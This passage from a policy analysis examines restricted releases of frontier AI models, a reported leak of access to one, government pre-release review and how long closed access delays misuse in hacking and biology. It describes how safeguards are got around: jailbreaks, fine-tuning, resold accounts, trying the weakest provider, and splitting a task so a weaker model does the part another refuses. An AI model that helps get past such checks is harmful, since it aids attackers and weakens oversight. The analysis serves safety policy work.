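Critics have focused on these low numbers. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic does publish a ledger with a short code for each finding. The code reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check them against the code to confirm that Anthropic didn't invent or alter the finding. Until then, the ledger doesn't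 help outsiders judge the flaws.

About five months into the project, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) compared the ledger with Anthropic's other figures. The ledger marked 202 findings as fixed, while the dashboard counted 421. Claude had also overrated the danger, calling 91.5% of flaws serious when maintainers called 51.3% of the same flaws serious. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also doubts Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the findings are real, because the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. This argument is weaker, since the low number of fixes may reflect slow patching and withdrawn findings made up only about 9% of the ledger.

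Companies that repair their own code can patch flaws much faster, even with a weaker model. Anthropic's business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. For much of the world's software, the shortage of people to check and repair flaws seems to matter more than access to the best model.

### A leak on the first day

A small group in a private Discord chat reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that member's access, along with information from an earlier leak at another company, to guess where the model was. Two weeks later they were still using it, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access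 through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

Vetted users got no head start over this group. Tech Brew (2026) points out that the group had Mythos before the US cybersecurity agency CISA did. David Lindner, a security chief quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thinks a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people probably had access through the approved companies. He also concludes that China must have got in, but the Discord case is very thin evidence for that.

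Adding partners makes a leak more likely. If each organisation had an independent 1% chance (an invented figure) of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. The provider can still cut off the intruders once it finds them.

### Unequal access and delayed benefits

Vetted access gives AI companies a great deal of power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm that gets the model can build products its competitors can't match, and the AI company that decides which firms to admit also earns money from them. When the government helps choose, as it did for GPT-5.6, political favour could also affect who gets access.

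Releasing to vetted users first makes everyone else wait for benefits that may have nothing to do with hacking. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, so ordinary programmers and scientists went without its other abilities for nine weeks. OpenAI said of the GPT-5.6 preview that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises" and should not become the long-term default. Releasing a guarded version on the same day, as Anthropic now does, removes most of this drawback, but it depends entirely on the safeguards, which Anthropic said in May were not yet strong enough.

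Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, an article for Lawfare, acknowledge these drawbacks and add that restricted access makes it harder for outsiders to check what a company says about its model. They still think a head start is worth having, because people could otherwise find flaws faster than anyone can fix them. But they argue that, besides keeping a model from attackers, somebody has to get its benefits to defenders who can't use it on their own, such as hospitals, ports and water companies.

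Ee and Kraprayoon divide this work into three parts. The first is deciding whom to help first. This could mean starting with cloud and security companies, because they serve many customers, or with power, water and transport, because attacks on them would do the most harm. The second is turning a model into tools that these organisations can run safely. One US programme is spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals and tests its tools on simulated hospital systems. The third is sending engineers to install the tools and work with the staff. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for much of this, because small organisations with little money don't attract security firms.

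Their case fits well with the evidence on patching, but their programme would take much longer than 63 days. They note that training enough skilled staff could take years. So governments would have to build the programme before the next restricted model appears, and use each head start to put better models into tools defenders already have.

In August, Anthropic put Mythos 5 behind security products that give users a finished result, such as a suggested patch, but don't let them instruct the model. A hospital can then benefit from the model through a product it already uses, without passing Anthropic's vetting. The risk is lower than with direct access, but a customer could still submit open-source code that other people rely on, and a list of its flaws would help an attacker even without a working attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*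 (2026) also announces $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

### Government review before release

On June 2, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that gives the US government a part in vetted access. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the government such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches, which addresses the main bottleneck in Glasswing.

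An earlier draft of the order allowed the government up to 90 days of early access, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order doesn't set how long the partners' early access lasts. If a developer gave the government 30 days and then gave its partners the 63 days that Glasswing's first group had, the public would wait 93 days.

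The order states that it doesn't authorise any compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model. But outsiders can't easily see how the voluntary system works. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that officials showed the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on August 4 but had no plans to publish it. Keeping the tests secret makes sense, since publishing them could help attackers. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on choosing partners, because a company the government leaves out can't tell why.

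Some members of Congress want a mandatory system. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of December 4, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on releases by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill requiring independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Its revised version still sets no binding federal safety standards.

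Compulsory approval would close a gap in the voluntary system, where one company can hold a model back for two months while a competitor releases something similar after two weeks. It would also give officials more power to favour some companies over others, so the criteria and deadlines for a decision would matter a lot. It would do little to stop a developer in another country from publishing its weights.

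## How much time closed access buys

A classifier, a ban or a restricted release delays a misuser only until they can get the same help from another model. How long closed access delays misuse therefore depends on the easiest way still available to get that help, which differs for a lone amateur, a criminal group and a state.

### A formula for the lag

The formula below combines the different routes. It is an illustration, and most of its terms have no good measurements. For a misuser with budget *b*,

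lag = min over models *i* of [*tᵢ* + *dᵢ*(*b*)] − *t₀*

Here *t₀* is the date when a company first releases the capability, *tᵢ* is the date when model *i* reaches it, and *dᵢ*(*b*) is how long that model's safeguards then hold against someone with budget *b*. The budget includes skill and patience as well as money. "Min" means the smallest of the results. Jailbreaks, fine-tuning and stolen accounts all shorten *d*. For an open-weight model *d* is close to zero, although someone without suitable hardware needs time or money to get the model running.

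In an invented example, closed model A launches at month 0 with a new dangerous ability, and its safeguards hold for nine months. A rival closed model, B, matches it at month 4, and a misuser gets past B's safeguards immediately. An open-weight model matches both at month 7.

- A: 0 + 9 = 9
- B: 4 + 0 = 4
- Open weights: 7 + 0 = 7

The lag is four months, and it would still be four if A's safeguards had held for 18 months instead of nine. If B's safeguards had also held for nine months, B would not have helped until month 13, and the lag would have been seven months because the open weights would have come first. If A's developer had published its weights at launch, the lag would have been about zero. Closed access therefore added four months, and could have added at most seven.

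A's safeguards still matter in the first four months. If they held for only one month, the lag would be one month. After month 4, they no longer delay this misuser, but they still block some honest users by mistake.

The formula assumes that a broken safeguard stays broken, but a provider may patch it, which matters to a misuser who needs help for months. It also treats the dates as independent, though A's launch may lead to an earlier open-weights release through distillation.

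### The weakest provider

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several others, so everyone's security depends heavily on "the weakest collection of reachable, frontier models". The lowest cost FAR.AI found was $24, for getting hacking help from Grok 4.5.

More providers shorten the lag even if none is careless. Suppose each company's safeguards are equally likely to last two months or ten, an average of six. If two companies release equally capable models on the same day, a misuser waits ten months only if both sets of safeguards last that long, which happens one time in four, so the average wait falls to four months. With five companies, it falls to about two and a quarter months. This assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If the same jailbreaks work on every model, the safeguards tend to fail together, and extra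 providers shorten the wait by less.

A model with weak safeguards is useful to an attacker only if it can do what the attacker needs. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. For an attacker who needs that much skill, a weaker model won't be enough, even if it complies with every request. Such an attacker has few models to choose from, but will have more as competitors catch up.

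Misusers can also combine models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests of one model at a time miss this. A well-guarded model might do the parts of a project that look harmless, while a weaker one does the part the first refuses. The combination counts as one more model in the formula, and it may be capable enough for the project before any single unguarded model is.

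Keeping specialised biology software closed buys less time if AI agents can recreate it from limited public information. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether agents can recreate such a tool, and AISI expects them to get better at this.

The weakest provider could fix its problem by adopting defences that other developers already use. But B's developer would pay for the computing and lose the customers it blocked by mistake, while most of the benefit would go to other people. That is a good argument for a shared minimum standard. In the example, bringing B up to A's level adds three months, while any further work on A adds nothing.

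### Closed models compared with open ones

Stanford HAI argued in a 2024 brief that closed models which customers can fine-tune are "much closer to open-access models in risk profile". It therefore advised policymakers to worry less about whether a model is open or closed and more about how people use it. In the formula, a fine-tuning service brings *d* close to zero for the model it offers. This was a serious concern when six large companies offered such services or planned to, but it matters much less now that open weights have caught up with GPT-5, the newest model on Microsoft's list.

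The brief's comparison also gives too little weight to the fact that a closed model can be patched or withdrawn. In the Fable 5 recall, as the newsletter *Five Things* (2026) puts it, the government "reached into Anthropic and switched off its best model". The formula has the same weakness because it counts only the time until first access. A closed model that is jailbroken only for its first two weeks gets the same lag as one that anybody can download.

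Monitoring depends on the provider choosing to do it. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that Anthropic acted voluntarily when it found five cases of scientists using Claude for worrying biological research, and that no law protects against such use. Monitoring also becomes much less useful once an open-weight model is equally good, since a banned user can switch. It still has some value, because plenty of criminals kept using Claude when they could have downloaded a model that was nearly as capable.

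Another view is that openness and safeguards matter only if the model adds something to what the misuser already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains this with ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is everything that actor can use to get there, including money, expertise, materials and staff. A state already has most of its ladder, while a novice has almost none. AI may supply some of what is missing. For example, it can explain how to enrich uranium, but it can't supply centrifuges.

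The formula therefore includes only models that get the actor to the gate. If all the missing steps are physical, no model counts, however badly guarded it is. But as with Anthropic's severity scale, the comparison changes as open-weight models improve, so a closed model can stop adding risk by this measure even though the world has become more dangerous.

Delaying the spread of a capability can be useful even if everyone knows the delay will end. Some opponents of controls argue that they are pointless because they wouldn't stop the spread. Toner agrees that the capability will spread, but objects that leaving the argument there "doesn't help at all with the underlying problem".

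The value of this extra time depends on how long the preparations take. RAND, a policy research organisation, published a plan in August 2026 for nine layers of defence against AI-assisted biological attacks. The hardest need more than four years to build, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). A seven-month lag would cover about 15% of that time. Even simpler work is late, such as the US government's update to its framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which was due in August 2025 and, CSIS reports, was still unfinished a year later.

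### What AI adds for hackers

RAND also ran a randomised trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 157 people to attempt three complete attacks on practice systems, and let half of the participants use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Access to AI generally made no statistically significant difference to how many succeeded. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by five for more technical people. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

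The models' refusals inconvenienced people more than they stopped them. Half of the people with AI access got at least one refusal, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times.

These results went out of date within months. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6 as available in April, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it instructions that showed no real knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a process got stuck. The people in the trial had used AI as a chatbot and had to understand and apply its advice, whereas Claude Code did the work itself.

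For these tasks, the lag was close to zero for any novice who could install Claude Code, a public product whose safeguards did not prevent the attacks. Open weights matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks that June, but by then a novice didn't need them. However, nobody was defending the practice systems, and a provider has good reason to allow such exercises because students learn from them. A real attack might fail more often or trigger more safeguards.

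Some real attacks by unskilled people have succeeded. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a beginner who breached 14 companies with Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools. Another hacker reportedly used AI agents to break into more than 100 company websites for about $50 (*'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'*, IBTimes UK, 2026). News reports like these can't show how many other beginners tried and failed.

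A 72-hour hacking contest also suggests that AI helps weaker hackers most. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of 120 teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams, and that the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. The teams weren't assigned at random, so part of the gap may reflect who chose to use AI.

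AI mainly helps experienced criminals use familiar methods faster and at greater volume, according to the NCSC and the research covered in THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026).

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a frontier model can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the tasks that closed frontier models can complete become about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long in the four to seven months that open weights take to catch up. Defenders with the best closed model therefore keep an advantage, but each ability stays exclusive only briefly.

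### What AI adds in biology

AI greatly improves novices' performance on biology tasks done at a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 people without biological expertise difficult questions relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

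Nearly 90% of the participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. They could choose among several models, so this partly reflects the provider with the weakest safeguards. Only 11% used Claude Opus 4, which had stricter protection than Anthropic's earlier models.

In another study, which CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus. If 20% of people would succeed with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds means that about 54% would succeed with AI, or about 2.7 times as many.

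Laboratory work has been much harder to improve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025. They worked on separate tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

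AI users did get further through the individual steps. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Only nine people completed the main sequence, so the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from 2025 models, but it can't rule out a moderate one. It also suggests that stronger safeguards on those models would have prevented little harm of this kind by novices, because novices rarely finished even with unrestricted access.

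Some of the failures came from bad advice, which newer models may not give. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed participants' notebooks and conversations for one task, DNA assembly. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 31 used the wrong pieces or the wrong method. Of the 29 who got both right, 12 (41%) succeeded. The researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes behind the wrong choices.

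If better advice had led all 60 people to choose correctly and the same 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. It also covers only one task.

Biosecurity specialists disagree about how much protection inexperience gives. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that it gives little, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this view. Growing human cells was thought to be hard to learn without a teacher, yet 55% of the internet-only group managed it. But very few people in either group could complete the whole sequence, and unlike a real attacker, they didn't have to obtain equipment or materials.

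Steph Guerra, lead author of RAND's plan, said in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", as quoted in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). RAND considered only events about ten times the scale of COVID-19 or worse, so her statement is less reassuring about smaller attacks.

### Novices, criminal groups and states

In the invented example with three models, the lags can vary greatly between misusers. The table shows when each misuser first gets help from each model, and its numbers are also invented.

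| Misuser | Model A | Model B | Open weights | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Month 12 | Month 10 | Month 8 | 8 months |
| Criminal group | Month 9 | Month 4 | Month 7 | 4 months |
| State | Month 1 | Month 4 | Month 7 | 1 month |

Better safeguards on A would delay only the state, and better safeguards on B would delay only the criminal group. The novice would wait longer only if the open weights came later or were harder to run. A single figure for the lag therefore doesn't show which measure would delay which actor.

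Closed access now barely delays any of the three kinds of attacker in hacking that exploits known flaws. Novices can use public agents, and criminals already have open models and resold accounts. For the most advanced hacking, a novice may have to wait the full four to seven months until open weights arrive. A well-funded criminal group could wait much less if it can hire a specialist to jailbreak a closed model.

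States already have skilled hackers, so AI mostly lets them do more at once. A state with its own frontier developers can also use their models without safeguards. Closed access delays such a state only until its developers catch up.

In biology, closed access probably delays novices the most. They need help over weeks or months, so patching a jailbreak or banning an account can interrupt their project. That protection ends when an equally capable open-weight model is released, unless its developer has managed to leave the ability out. Leaving it out is probably easier for biological weapons than for hacking, because hacking skill develops from ordinary programming skill.

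Profit-seeking criminals have little reason to start a pandemic, so ideological groups are more relevant. RAND sorted possible attackers into six profiles and found that such groups are hard to deter but fairly easy to disrupt. Cutting off information and materials may be enough to stop lone attackers. Safeguards on closed models can help restrict the information, but only screening by suppliers can help keep the materials from them.

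A state programme has laboratories, materials and trained staff, and may be missing only a few details. One successful jailbreak or the state's own models could supply those. RAND concludes that such programmes mostly can't be blocked and that governments have to deter them instead. Experts also gain from specialised tools that novices can't use. CSIS describes researchers who used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria, then made and tested nearly 300, 16 of which worked. That took specially trained models and extensive laboratory work, so keeping a general chatbot closed would have made little difference.
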